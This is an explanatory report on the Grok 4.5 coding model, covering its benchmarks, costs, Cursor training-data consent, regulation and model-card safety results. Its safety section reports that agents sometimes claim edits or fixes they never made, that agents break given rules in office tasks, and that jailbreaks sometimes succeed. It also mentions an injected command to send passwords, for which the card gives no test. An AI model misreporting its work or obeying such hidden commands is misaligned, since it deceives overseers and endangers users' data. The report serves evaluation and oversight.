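Guessing is often tolerable in a coding agent, because if it invents a function that doesn't exist, the program fails when the agent runs it, and the agent can try again. But an invented figure in a market report causes no error message. SpaceXAI and Cursor were also selling Grok 4.5 for office work, and the result matters more for those customers than for programmers.

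### Cursor's own code in the training data

Cursor left its own benchmark, CursorBench, out of the launch charts. Cursor wrote in a footnote that Grok 4.5 "has an advantage" on it because its training data included an old copy of Cursor's code.

CursorBench draws on engineers' work on that same code, so the size of the advantage depends on when Cursor made the copy. A copy made after a given session probably contained the solution the engineer had accepted, which the model could have memorised. An earlier copy would only have made the model familiar with the project. Cursor has not published the date and says the exact effect is unclear.

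Leaving the score out was sensible. A high score on a company's own test would have looked like a strong result, and outsiders could not have discovered the problem because the code is private. Cursor says it has removed the code from the data for future models and is preparing a larger update to the benchmark. The accident should not have helped Grok 4.5 on the four tests in the launch table, which use other projects.

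But Cursor had no usable score for this model on the one test designed to reflect its customers' work.

### Developers' reports and later tests

Programmers who tried the model mostly agreed that it was the first Grok worth using for serious coding. In *Notes on Grok 4.5*, the software engineer Addy Osmani calls it the first Grok that comes close to the leading models and collects other people's experiences. One developer used it to remove a styling library from an entire project. The author Gene Kim got noticeably better output on an advanced engineering task, but also a few hallucinated Python errors. Another developer called it "not the best at anything, and not the cheapest either". Osmani would use it for fast, cost-sensitive work where mistakes matter less.

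AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmarks* (2026) reached a similar conclusion more systematically. Its author asks every model to build the same chat application from one prompt, reads the code by hand and scores it out of 100, with a second judge who does not know which model wrote it. Grok 4.5 was the first Grok to reach the top tier, but the author still recommended Opus or GPT for serious work. In the same update, regrading lowered GPT-5.5's score from 96 to 85, so even careful grading can shift a score by more than most of the gaps in SpaceXAI's table.

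Grok 4.5's best independent result came from the data company Mercor. Mercor's *Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 land on APEX* reports that the model solved 51.2% (±6 points) of the software tasks in its APEX-SWE test, behind only Fable 5. The model set a record of 65.0% on tasks that involve connecting several systems, and solved 37.3% of fault-diagnosis tasks.

Mercor's test also ranks the models very differently from DeepSWE. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.5's successor, solved 39.7% of the APEX-SWE tasks, more than 11 points below Grok 4.5. On DeepSWE 1.1, GPT-5.6 scored 72.7%, nearly 20 points above Grok 4.5. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* takes that score, presumably Sol's, from OpenAI's launch table. Both tests are meant to measure realistic software engineering, but a buyer would have favored different models depending on which one they saw.

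Grok 4.5 did less well on APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of professional work in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. It came seventh with 34.2%, compared with 38.5% for GPT-5.5 and 43.3% for Fable 5. Law was its weakest field. It fully completed 25.4% of the legal tasks but averaged 52.2% on them, which suggests it often did about half of what a task required.

The least favorable result comes from Vals AI's *Grok 4.5* (2026), which ranks the model 37th of 45 on the testing company's main index, with 44.7%, but second of 35 on another test, SkillsBench. The index ranking may include stronger models released after Grok 4.5, so it is weak evidence of how the model compared with Opus 4.8 at launch.

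### Was it "Opus-class"?

Musk's phrase has no fixed meaning, but his other comparison, to Opus 4.7, can be checked. AINews' *a quiet day* (2026) quotes him describing Grok 4.5 as "roughly comparable to Opus 4.7, but much faster". In the launch charts, Grok 4.5 beat Opus 4.7 on every test that included both, by 22 points on DeepSWE 1.0, 13 on SWE Marathon, 4.4 on Terminal-Bench and 0.4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Musk's description therefore understated the model's ability, at least in Grok Build.

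"Opus-class" is a fair description of Grok 4.5's coding but a little generous overall, judged against Opus 4.8, the model named in the memo. Grok 4.5 was ahead when each model ran in its maker's own software and behind in the common harness. Opus 4.8 was also better at office work in Artificial Analysis's test. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is about as close. Grok 4.5 was level with it on the Coding Agent Index and Terminal-Bench, ahead on the banking cases, and well behind on DeepSWE 1.1. Reuters reported that the memo said the model would be competitive "in some respects", and it was, in the quality of its work as well as its speed.

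The next day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely, and it replaced GPT-5.5 as the company's best generally available model. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported that the strongest version of GPT-5.6 scored 59 on the Intelligence Index, five points more than Grok 4.5, and that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, scored 57. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) found SpaceXAI's next model, Grok 4.6, level with GPT-5.6 Sol.

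## How much cheaper and faster was it?

On the coding tasks that Artificial Analysis ran, Grok 4.5 cost about half as much as GPT-5.5 and a third as much as Opus 4.8 at its highest setting. It finished those tasks faster than Opus 4.8 at that setting but slower than GPT-5.5.

Neither company published figures from before and after the efficiency delay that Reuters reported, so outsiders can only judge the finished model.

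### What sets the bill and the wait

The cost of a task depends on the price per token and the number of tokens used. The wait depends on how many tokens the model writes and how many it produces per second. Writing fewer tokens therefore reduces both. At $6 per million tokens and 80 tokens a second, a 2,000-token repair of the `median` function costs 1.2 cents and takes 25 seconds, while a 200-token repair costs 0.12 cents and takes 2.5 seconds.

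At launch, SpaceXAI charged much less per token than Anthropic did for Opus 4.8, or than OpenAI did for its model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* page. These are the prices per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Output | Faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $2 | $6 | $4 input, $18 output (in Cursor) |
| Opus 4.8 | $5 | $25 | $10 input, $50 output |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 | 2.5 times the normal cost (in Codex) |

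Anthropic's faster version runs at 2.5 times the normal speed and OpenAI's at 1.5 times. Cursor did not say how much faster its faster version of Grok 4.5 was, but even that version cost less per token than its rivals' ordinary versions.

Grok 4.5's prices double when a request exceeds 200,000 tokens, so 190,000 tokens of new input cost $0.38, but 210,000 cost $0.84. GPT-5.5's input price also doubles above 272,000 tokens, and its output price rises by half. Grok 4.5 is still cheaper at that length, but a programmer working on a large project has a good reason to keep requests below 200,000 tokens.

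### SpaceXAI's most flattering comparison

SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.5 wrote an average of 15,954 output tokens per SWE-Bench Pro task, compared with 67,020 for Opus 4.8. At launch prices, the output for one task cost

$$15{,}954 \times \frac{\$6}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \$0.10 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 67{,}020 \times \frac{\$25}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \$1.68$$

for Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.8, respectively. Opus 4.8's output cost 17.5 times as much. Price and token use contributed equally to that gap, since Opus 4.8 charged 4.2 times as much per output token and wrote 4.2 times as many of them.

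SpaceXAI ran this comparison against Opus 4.8 at "max" effort, the setting at which the model reasons longest. Anthropic's default is "high", two levels lower. The gap would have been smaller at the default, although Opus 4.8 would probably have solved fewer tasks too.

Token counts from different companies are also not exactly comparable, because each company splits text into tokens with its own program, called a *tokenizer*. Finout, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, says the tokenizer Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.7 raised costs by up to 35% for customers moving from Opus 4.6. Part of the 4.2-fold difference in tokens may therefore come from how Anthropic counts them. This doesn't affect the difference in dollars, because each company charges by its own count.

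### Why the whole bill shows a smaller gap

The 17.5-fold gap covers only output, but a coding agent's bill also includes a lot of input. A model keeps no memory between requests, so at each step the harness resends the whole job so far, including every file the model has read. Companies store the repeated part, called *cached input*, and charge less for it.

At launch, Grok 4.5's cached input cost $0.50 per million tokens, exactly the same as GPT-5.5's. Suppose an agent reads 50,000 tokens of code, resends them 20 times as it works, and writes 10,000 tokens in total. The bill would be:

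| Tokens | Grok 4.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 of new input | $0.10 | $0.25 |
| 1,000,000 of cached input | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 10,000 of output | $0.06 | $0.30 |
| Total | $0.66 | $1.05 |

GPT-5.5's output costs five times as much as Grok 4.5's, but its total bill is only 1.6 times as high. SpaceXAI's price page later listed cached input at $0.30. At that price, Grok 4.5's total in this example would be $0.46.

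### The measured cost of a task

Artificial Analysis found that Grok 4.5 cost $0.31 per task on its Intelligence Index. In its July comparison, GPT-5.5 cost $0.99, Opus 4.8 at max effort cost $1.80 and Fable 5 cost $2.75. Opus 4.8 therefore cost about six times as much as Grok 4.5, which is well below 17.5 times but still a large difference between models with similar scores.

Coding tasks cost more because they take many more steps. Artificial Analysis put the cost of Grok 4.5 in Grok Build at about $2.50 per task. Codex running GPT-5.5 cost $5.07, and Claude Code running Fable 5 cost $11.80. The firm's article gives both $2.49 and $2.59 for Grok 4.5 without explaining the difference, which is too small to affect the comparison.

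Grok 4.5 cost less than GPT-5.5 for different reasons on the two tests. On the Intelligence Index, it wrote about 14,000 output tokens per task and GPT-5.5 wrote about 16,000, so most of the saving must have come from lower prices. SpaceXAI's claim of "roughly 2x the token efficiency" of comparable models does not hold for output tokens against GPT-5.5 on this test.

On coding tasks, the difference was larger than claimed. Grok 4.5 used 1.9 million tokens per task, including input, while GPT-5.5 used 6.2 million, more than three times as many. But GPT-5.5 cost only twice as much per task. Dividing cost by tokens gives about $1.31 per million for Grok 4.5 and $0.82 for GPT-5.5, so Grok 4.5 cost more per token on average, despite its lower list prices. Cached input is cheaper, and it probably made up a smaller share of Grok 4.5's tokens, since an agent that takes fewer steps resends less input.

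The effort setting matters as much as the choice of model. In August, Artificial Analysis published updated results for the two companies' tools in *Claude CodeとGrok Build* and *CodexとGrok Build*. The results use a revised version of its coding index, and each model ran in its maker's harness.

| Model and effort | Coding score | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, high | 64 | $2.44 | 15.5 |
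| Opus 4.8, max | 62 | $7.72 | 23.1 |
| Opus 4.8, high (default) | 58 | $3.78 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 61 | $4.75 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.5, medium (default) | 55 | $2.65 | 6.4 |

At their default settings, both rivals were much closer to Grok 4.5 in cost, with GPT-5.5 only 21 cents more expensive, but they also scored six and nine points lower. Customers who wanted the best result from these three models would have saved a lot by choosing Grok 4.5, while those with easy tasks might hardly have noticed the difference.

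Cursor already sold a far cheaper model, Composer 2.5. In *Cursor CLI vs. Grok Build*, Artificial Analysis measured its cost at $0.09 per coding task, less than a twentieth of Grok 4.5's, but the model scored only 38.

### Was it faster?

SpaceXAI advertised 80 tokens per second under the heading "Faster than flash models", meaning the small, quick models sold for simple work. Artificial Analysis later measured 67 tokens per second in *Grok 4.5 (High) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析* and 60 in *GPT-5.6 Sol (Max) vs. Grok 4.5 (High)*. Speeds vary with how busy a company's computers are, so SpaceXAI may well have reached 80 at launch. LLMBase's *Model Comparison* puts GPT-5.5 at about 67 in April, so Grok 4.5 had little or no advantage over it in raw speed.

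For a short question, Grok 4.5 was still much faster than a rival set to reason for a long time. In the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort, Grok 4.5 began its answer after about 11 seconds and Sol after 92. Sol then generated text faster, at 102 tokens per second, but its full response took 97 seconds, compared with 19 for Grok 4.5. In April, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort had a similar delay of 73 seconds before its first token.

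On coding tasks, the order was reversed, and GPT-5.5 at its highest effort finished in about two-thirds of the time Grok 4.5 took, even though it used far more tokens. Artificial Analysis counts the time the agent is running, excluding preparation and grading, but does not break that time down, so the cause is unclear. Grok 4.5 may have run slower commands, or Codex may have done more of its work in parallel.

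Grok 4.5 took a third less time than Opus 4.8 at max effort, but about a fifth more than Opus 4.8 at default effort. Musk's description of an "Opus-class model, but faster" is therefore fair only when Opus 4.8 runs at max effort. In July, the press also gave speed as the reason to expect Grok 4.5 to compete with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but its low cost turned out to be the stronger argument.

### Rivals cut their prices within weeks

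OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the day after Grok 4.5, in three sizes. The smallest, Luna, cost $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), so it undercut Grok 4.5 on input and matched it on output. Meta and Moonshot followed with new models of their own. By 17 July, Artificial Analysis had these results for its Intelligence Index:

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
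|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | $0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 55 | $0.55 |
| Grok 4.5 | 54 | $0.31 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 51 | $0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | $0.21 |

No model in the table matched Grok 4.5's score for less money, though it was no longer the cheapest model near the top. Terra, the nearest competitor above it, scored one point more at almost twice the cost.

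Grok 4.5's lead over Luna in coding looked smaller at first. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) gave Luna 75 on the coding index, one point behind Grok 4.5. The article's percentages imply that Luna cost roughly $1.40 per task, a little over half as much as Grok 4.5. But on the revised index in August, Grok 4.5 led by seven points, with Luna on 57. The August version had stricter checks against cheating, which is a reason to prefer it.

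OpenAI made a bigger price cut on 30 July. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced that Luna would cost 80% less, at $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, and Terra 20% less, at $2 and $12. Artificial Analysis's August figure for Luna, $1.51 per coding task, probably still reflects the old price, because it is so close to the July figure. If so, the cut would have lowered Luna's cost per task to about 30 cents, an eighth of Grok 4.5's. Terra's would have fallen from $2.70 to $2.16, slightly below Grok 4.5's, though Terra scored four points lower.

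The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) wrote that Luna's new price "completely changes the landscape" for cheaper models and moved a demonstration site from a Google model to Luna the same day. Grok 4.5 still scored higher, but many jobs can be done with a lower-scoring model.

The larger models became cheaper more slowly. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists a promotional price for Sol of $4 for input and $20 for output from 21 August. Price lists that Amplifying collected show that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Sol cost $2 for input and $10 for output by October. OpenAI's flagship cost five times as much as Grok 4.5 for output in July, but its successor cost less than twice as much as Grok 4.5 three months later.

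### Efficiency or subsidy?

A low price can mean that a model is cheap to run, or that its owner is accepting a loss to win customers. SpaceXAI has not published its running costs. When OpenAI cut its prices, it said that improvements to its software had reduced the cost of serving its models by 20%, but that alone can't account for an 80% cut.

SpaceXAI promoted Grok 4.5 by giving it away for a limited time in Grok Build and Cursor. Cursor also doubled the usage included in its subscriptions for the first week, though its documentation later gave the end date as 21 July, almost a week after that first week ended. The regular price might be promotional too. The Decoder compared the pricing to the strategy of Chinese companies such as Zhipu and DeepSeek, which build models that come close to the leading ones and then compete on price.

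Grok 4.5's price could plausibly cover the rent on the chips that run it, even if they sat idle for part of the day. Anthropic pays SpaceX about $3,850 per chip each month, or $5.27 an hour. To earn that from output alone at $6 per million tokens, a chip running Grok 4.5 would have to generate about 244 tokens per second, enough for three customers at the advertised speed. AI chips normally serve many requests at once, and customers also pay for input. This rough estimate leaves out the cost of training the model, and the chips Anthropic rents may differ from those that run Grok 4.5.

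SpaceX also gives up rent whenever it uses a chip for its own model. Axios pointed out that SpaceX leases capacity to Anthropic and Google from the same pool, and may have to choose between those customers and its own models as its needs grow. If chips became scarcer, SpaceX could charge more rent for them, and a price of $6 would be harder to justify.

Grok 4.5 cost less than GPT-5.5 on coding tasks because it used less than a third as many tokens. That saving came from real efficiency, since a subsidy can only lower the price of each token. Its cost advantage on the Intelligence Index depended much more on SpaceXAI's prices, which the company could raise at any time.

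## What was disclosed about the model's training data and safety?

SpaceXAI produced a summary of Grok 4.5's training data, dated launch day, and a *model card* describing the model's tests and limits, dated six days later. Cursor's customers can't learn from either document whose work went into the model. The card contains many safety results from SpaceXAI's own testing, but it names no outside safety tester.

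### What a coding session leaves behind

Cursor has described its data only in general terms. A record of a developer's work could hold a lot, as an invented example shows. A programmer at an insurance company opens a private project in Cursor, chooses Claude and asks why the typical claim looks too low. The editor sends Claude the question and the file with the faulty `median` function. Claude proposes the partial fix that returns 2. The programmer runs it on last month's claims, and the output lists customers' names and payments. The programmer rejects the edit, types "still wrong, it sorts as text", and accepts Claude's second attempt.

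The record now contains the company's code, its customers' details, the programmer's own words and several paragraphs written by a rival's model. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) refers to "anonymized Cursor workflow data" but doesn't explain what SpaceXAI and Cursor removed. Deleting the programmer's name would protect the programmer but leave the company's code in the record.

### Whose data could Cursor use?

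Whether Cursor could train on users' code depended mainly on a setting called Privacy Mode. If a user turned it off, the June 2026 version of Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* allowed the company to store their code, prompts and editor actions and train its models on them. ConductAtlas (2026), which archives companies' terms, recorded a similar permission in May. This applied even to customers who paid a model company directly and used their own account keys, because their requests still passed through Cursor's servers.

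Cursor promised not to train on customer data when Privacy Mode was on. Its privacy policy made exceptions for material that users reported to Cursor, such as feedback, and material flagged for a security review. ConductAtlas noted that under the May version of the data page, Cursor could also store some code in Privacy Mode to provide extra features, though storing code does not mean training on it.

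New users choose the setting when they create an account. Martisiute (2026), in *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide*, admits to allowing training by accident. For teams, Privacy Mode is on by default, and an administrator can stop members from turning it off, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*. Many companies also have their own contracts with Cursor. Most of the customer data in Grok 4.5 therefore probably came from individual users, some of whom may not have realised what they had agreed to.

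### Did their consent extend to SpaceX?

In its *Terms of Service*, Cursor promises not to train on customers' content, or let any third party do so, unless the customer has explicitly agreed. ConductAtlas captured the same clause in May, during the joint training. SpaceX was a third party until it completed its purchase of Cursor in August, so whether the clause allowed it to train on users' content before then depends on what they had agreed to when they turned Privacy Mode off.

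The data page referred to training "our models". Cursor can argue that Grok 4.5 is one of them, since it helped to train the model and may own it jointly under the compute agreement. But in February, Cursor made a stricter promise in its Slack app directory entry, where it wrote that it might store some data when Privacy Mode was off, "but never for third-party training". A user who relied on that promise would not have expected their work to help train a model that SpaceXAI sells under its own brand.

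Users with older accounts have a further reason to object. In June, the data page allowed Cursor to share prompts and limited technical data with the makers of models that users chose, including xAI, but exempted accounts created before 15 October 2025. ConductAtlas shows that Cursor removed both the sharing provision and the exemption from the version dated 15 July, a week after the launch, and added SpaceXAI to the providers whose policies users should read. ConductAtlas rated the change as minor and thought Cursor's handling of data had probably not changed. The exemption may have covered only requests to a chosen model, but it gave long-standing users some reason to think that other AI companies would not receive their prompts.

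Anonymising the data doesn't fully answer these objections. Cursor's terms let it give outsiders de-identified "usage data", but exclude prompts, code and suggestions from that category. A log entry showing that someone rejected an edit might qualify, but the edit itself would not. A later version of Cursor's *Privacy Policy* also lets the company share personal data with a parent company and disclose it during an acquisition. Those clauses explain what SpaceX may receive as Cursor's owner, but they are a weaker basis for training a SpaceX model months before the purchase.

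In June, Penn's *Warning* (2026) advised individual users to request deletion of their data before the deal closed. That was probably too late to affect much of Grok 4.5's training, since the joint work had already been running for months. The blogger onyxdigital's main complaint, in *Four months before the deal closed, the data was already moving*, is that SpaceX benefited from developers' data while the acquisition was still only an option or awaiting approval. The companies' statements support that timeline. It is harder to judge whether Cursor broke its promise, because that depends on whether "our models" can include one built with SpaceX.

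### Text written by rival models

In their standard terms, OpenAI and Anthropic have long restricted the use of their models' output to build competing models. Cursor also forbids its users to train a competing model on its suggestions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms don't settle what Cursor could do, because it had a custom contract with OpenAI and may have had one with Anthropic.

Many of the agents in Cursor's records would have been running Claude or a GPT model, so the training data would include text from those models unless Cursor filtered it out. Cursor could also have kept the text as context but excluded its tokens from the training loss, so that Grok 4.5 wasn't trained to imitate it. Neither launch post mentions either measure.

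OpenAI has accused xAI, but not Cursor, of breaking OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) states that Musk admitted under oath earlier in the year that xAI had violated them, and that xAI's own terms are similar. The post contains no reply from SpaceX. OpenAI did not connect the violation to Grok 4.5 or Cursor's data, and it praised Cursor's team.

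### The official training summaries

The EU AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content on a standard form. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) was the company's first, according to Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. These are the highest bands on the form and have no upper limit. Maynard found that an open model with only three billion parameters falls in the same band for text.

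xAI answered "yes" to every category of source, including licensed data, private data from third parties and data from users. OpenAI had done the same for GPT-5.5. But xAI's summary never mentions Cursor. Under user data, it describes only interactions with Grok. The form also asks for private third-party datasets "if publicly known", and xAI answered "Not applicable". On the same date, Cursor was announcing that trillions of tokens of its data had gone into the model. xAI may have considered Cursor a joint developer and not a third party, or included its data in a vague entry about unnamed partners.

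SpaceXAI updated the EU summary on 12 August to cover Grok 4.6, which it made by training Grok 4.5 further. The new version does mention anonymised Cursor data, but only for the further training. According to the July model card, Grok 4.5 itself had already been trained on such data, so someone who read only the EU summary would think it was first used in Grok 4.6.

The available dates fit the account that Cursor's data came after pretraining. SpaceXAI gives January 2026 as the pretraining cutoff in the card, the companies signed their compute agreement in April, and the EU summary includes data collected as late as June.

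California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post a high-level summary covering 12 kinds of information, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). These include the sources or owners of the datasets, so a complete summary for Grok 4.5 would presumably name Cursor.

xAI sued to overturn the law three days before it took effect. It argued that the summaries would reveal trade secrets, although Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs, according to Hattingh, a legal commentator. A federal court refused to suspend the law on 4 March (AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*), and the appeal was still open in July, as CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) shows. The duty to publish therefore applied when Grok 4.5 came out. The launch posts and the model card don't mention a California summary, though SpaceXAI could have posted one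 elsewhere on its site.

### The model card came six days later

Grok 4.5 went on sale without a model card. handyai pointed this out the next day and warned companies that need one for regulatory reviews not to use the model yet. Osmani, who liked the model's coding, also asked SpaceXAI to publish its safeguards. The company had also released Grok 4 without a model card a year earlier, as Nolan (2025) described in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, and xAI published one later.

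The card for Grok 4.5 is dated 14 July, and SpaceXAI revised it on 20 July. Its stated main purpose is to describe what the model can do, and about eight of its 28 pages deal with safety. In the card, SpaceXAI reports running SWE-Bench Pro with controls against reward hacking, which settles one question from the launch charts. The fairer comparison is with the score Composer 2.5 got when Cursor blocked most ways of looking up fixes. Grok 4.5 beat that score by about 11 points.

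The card contains mistakes, including one that the revision introduced. The first version gave Grok 4.5 a score of 85.3% on DeepSearchQA, a test of web research, and gave Opus 4.8 84.8%. The revised version lists 38.4% and 40.7%. Those are the two models' scores on RelBench, a test of predictions from databases, so someone probably copied the wrong numbers.

A more important discrepancy is whether SpaceXAI ran the biology tests with safeguards on, which can hide what the model knows. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, Grok 4.5 scored 90.9% in biology and 87.3% in chemistry. SpaceXAI wrote in the first version that the safeguards were on. The revision reports the same scores, but the section's introduction describes tests without safeguards. One description may be wrong, or the safeguards may never have affected an answer.

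### Cybersecurity

Cursor wrote in its launch post that it had "added new safeguards reflecting the model's cybersecurity capabilities", but did not describe them. Part of the reason might be the model's results in the model card on CyberGym, which tests whether an agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, including by building working attacks. SpaceXAI ran the test with safeguards off and took the scores for rival models from those models' developers.

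| Model | CyberGym score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% |
| Grok 4.5 | 80.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7% |

Grok 4.5 was slightly better at this than Opus 4.8 and clearly better than GPT-5.5, the two models in the staff memo. The first version of the card made Opus 4.8 look incapable, with a score of 0.0%, because it compared Grok without safeguards to Anthropic's model with safeguards, which refused the tasks. SpaceXAI corrected this in the revision by using Anthropic's own figure.

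SpaceXAI tested the safeguards with HackerBench, an internal test that mixes harmful, borderline and harmless requests. A model does well if it refuses the harmful requests but not the harmless ones. SpaceXAI concluded that the model it sells refuses "the large majority" of clearly harmful hacking requests.

SpaceXAI describes three layers of protection: training the model to refuse, standing instructions, and filters that check requests as they arrive. It says the model "may be" used with these filters, which leaves open whether every product has them. SpaceXAI says its general refusal results apply to Grok Build as well as to chat, but it doesn't mention Cursor in that statement. A Cursor customer can't tell whether the editor uses SpaceXAI's filters, its own, or both.

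### Other safety results

SpaceXAI treats its biology and chemistry tests as checks against a safety threshold, and wrote that Grok 4.5's knowledge was "sub-threshold". The model scored 65.5% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which involves solving problems in laboratory work. SpaceXAI did not state the threshold in the card, so readers can't judge how far below it that score is.

With all safeguards on, the model refused 97.9% of dangerous questions about biology and 96.7% of those about chemistry. About one in 48 and one in 30, respectively, got past them. SpaceXAI also tried *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a model into answering a forbidden request, and reports that 0.73% of them succeeded. That is low for one attempt, but attackers can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the probability of at least one success in 100 would be

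$$1-(1-0.0073)^{100} \approx 0.52$$

Real jailbreak attempts aren't independent, and a company may suspend an account that keeps making them. SpaceXAI did not publish the number of prompts or the methods it used. The jailbreak rate is lower than the 1.1% in its general refusal test, which involved no jailbreak attempts. The two tests must have used quite different requests, so the lower rate doesn't mean that attacks make the model safer.

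SpaceXAI's jailbreak test put attacks in the user's message or the standing instructions. It is also important to test a coding agent against commands that attackers hide in the files and web pages it reads, such as "send the passwords to this address". The card contains no results for such attacks, though SpaceXAI may have tested them without publishing the outcome.

SpaceXAI's internal test FalseClaimBench compares an agent's report of its work with the actual state of the files, to catch claims about edits or fixes the agent never made. Grok 4.5's reports were fully true 84% of the time, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8. The first version of the model card also gave GPT-5.5 a score of 65%, which SpaceXAI removed from the revision. Grok 4.5's lead is large, but SpaceXAI wrote the test, and about one in six of Grok 4.5's reports was still partly false.

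AutomationBench-AA, an outside test, measures how often agents break the rules they were given while doing office work in 40 simulated applications. handyai reported that Grok 4.5 broke the rules more often than Opus 4.8, with 0.63 violations per task compared with 0.55, or about 50 more over the test's 657 tasks. However, Grok 4.5 completed more of the work.

### What the safety framework promised

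xAI had published a Frontier AI Framework, its policy for severe risks. According to Longterm Wiki, the policy covers malicious use, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of control over a model. It also sets numerical thresholds and describes how xAI will test against them.

In April, xAI followed that structure in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which cites the framework and assesses both kinds of risk. The card also covers harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to influence people in damaging ways.

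The Grok 4.5 card does not cite the framework, include a test of manipulation, or have a section on loss of control. It does give results for dishonesty (0.67%) and *sycophancy* (0.01%), the tendency to give up a correct answer when a user disagrees. SpaceXAI considers both relevant to controlling a model. SpaceXAI may have run all the framework tests and published only some. But the card gives readers less information for checking whether SpaceXAI followed its own policy than the card it published three months earlier, which was organised around that policy.

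Outside companies tested Grok 4.5 mainly for ability. The card lists Datacurve, Mercor and Artificial Analysis as sources of performance scores, but not as safety evaluators with early access to the model. SpaceXAI may have used such an evaluator privately, but customers can't give it credit for undisclosed work.

### The delayed EU release

SpaceXAI left the European Union out of the launch and wrote that access should follow in mid-July. Cursor expected access there "in the coming weeks" and later updated its notice to say the model was available everywhere. Neither company gave a reason for the exclusion.

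The EU training summary gives 14 July as the date the model entered the European market, the same date as the first model card. SpaceXAI may have wanted to finish its documents before selling in Europe. But the training summary is dated 8 July, so it can't have been the main obstacle. SpaceXAI may also have needed more time to meet duties under the AI Act that the public can't see.

The Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a threshold Grok 4.5 almost certainly exceeded. The maker of such a model must test it, including by simulating attacks on it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act doesn't require the maker to publish all the results, so a test's absence from the model card isn't evidence that SpaceXAI broke European law.

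### California's rule on safety reports

California's SB 53 is stricter about timing. It requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model before or at release, and a model card can serve as that report. Large developers must include their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators took part.

The law covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The rough estimate for Grok 4.5's training is higher, but too uncertain to show whether the law applied. If it did, SpaceXAI needed a report by 8 July, and a card dated 14 July would have been six days late unless another document met the requirement on time. The card also doesn't say what role outside evaluators had, or whether there were any.

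## What did the joint model change for Cursor, SpaceXAI and their rivals?

By December 2026, Cursor's editor was called Grok Build, but it still offered models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. SpaceXAI had released two more joint models, which were better than Grok 4.5 but did not surpass the leading models. The company was earning far more from renting chips to its competitors than from selling Grok.

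### Could Cursor stay neutral?

Ehsan (2026) writes in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that developers chose Cursor partly because it seemed neutral about whose model they used. Cursor was never entirely neutral, since it also sold Composer. But Composer was mainly a cheap alternative to the leading models, while Grok 4.5 competed with them directly. From 14 August, Cursor also had an owner that profited when customers chose Grok.

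The case that neutrality must end is mostly about money. Semafor's *SpaceX wins big with Cursor* points out that SpaceX can collect both the subscription and the payment for the model when a customer picks Grok. If a customer uses $100 worth of Claude tokens, most of that money goes to Anthropic. With $100 worth of Grok tokens, SpaceX keeps everything except the cost of running the model.

Kilo, which makes a competing coding tool, argued in *Congratulations Cursor on being acquired by SpaceX!* that customers get fewer choices whenever an AI lab buys such a tool. Kilo has an interest in saying this because it advertises the choice it offers, but its example, Anthropic's cutoff of Windsurf, did happen.

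The argument for letting Cursor customers choose among different companies' models is that no company's model stays the best for long. Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Grok 4.5 and the general release of GPT-5.6 all came within six weeks. When Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 in June, Cursor customers could pick another model and keep working in the same editor. Cursor would lose that advantage if it offered only Grok. Its customers can leave easily, and SpaceX had just paid $60 billion for the business.

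SpaceX can also favour its own models while keeping rival models available in Cursor. When SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.6 in August, it doubled the usage included in Cursor subscriptions for the first week. This kind of steering seems more likely than a ban on rivals, because it raises Grok's share without driving away people who insist on Claude.

### OpenAI left and came back

OpenAI posed the first serious threat to Cursor's range of models. On 28 August, two weeks after the purchase closed, it told SpaceX that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited period after a change of owner. Cursor could keep the existing OpenAI models until the cutoff but would not get new ones, including the forthcoming Astra.

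OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It wrote that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter. It also cited Musk's admission that xAI had used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own, a practice known as *distillation* (Engadget, *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, 2026). A coding editor that records its users' sessions could supply a lot of such output.

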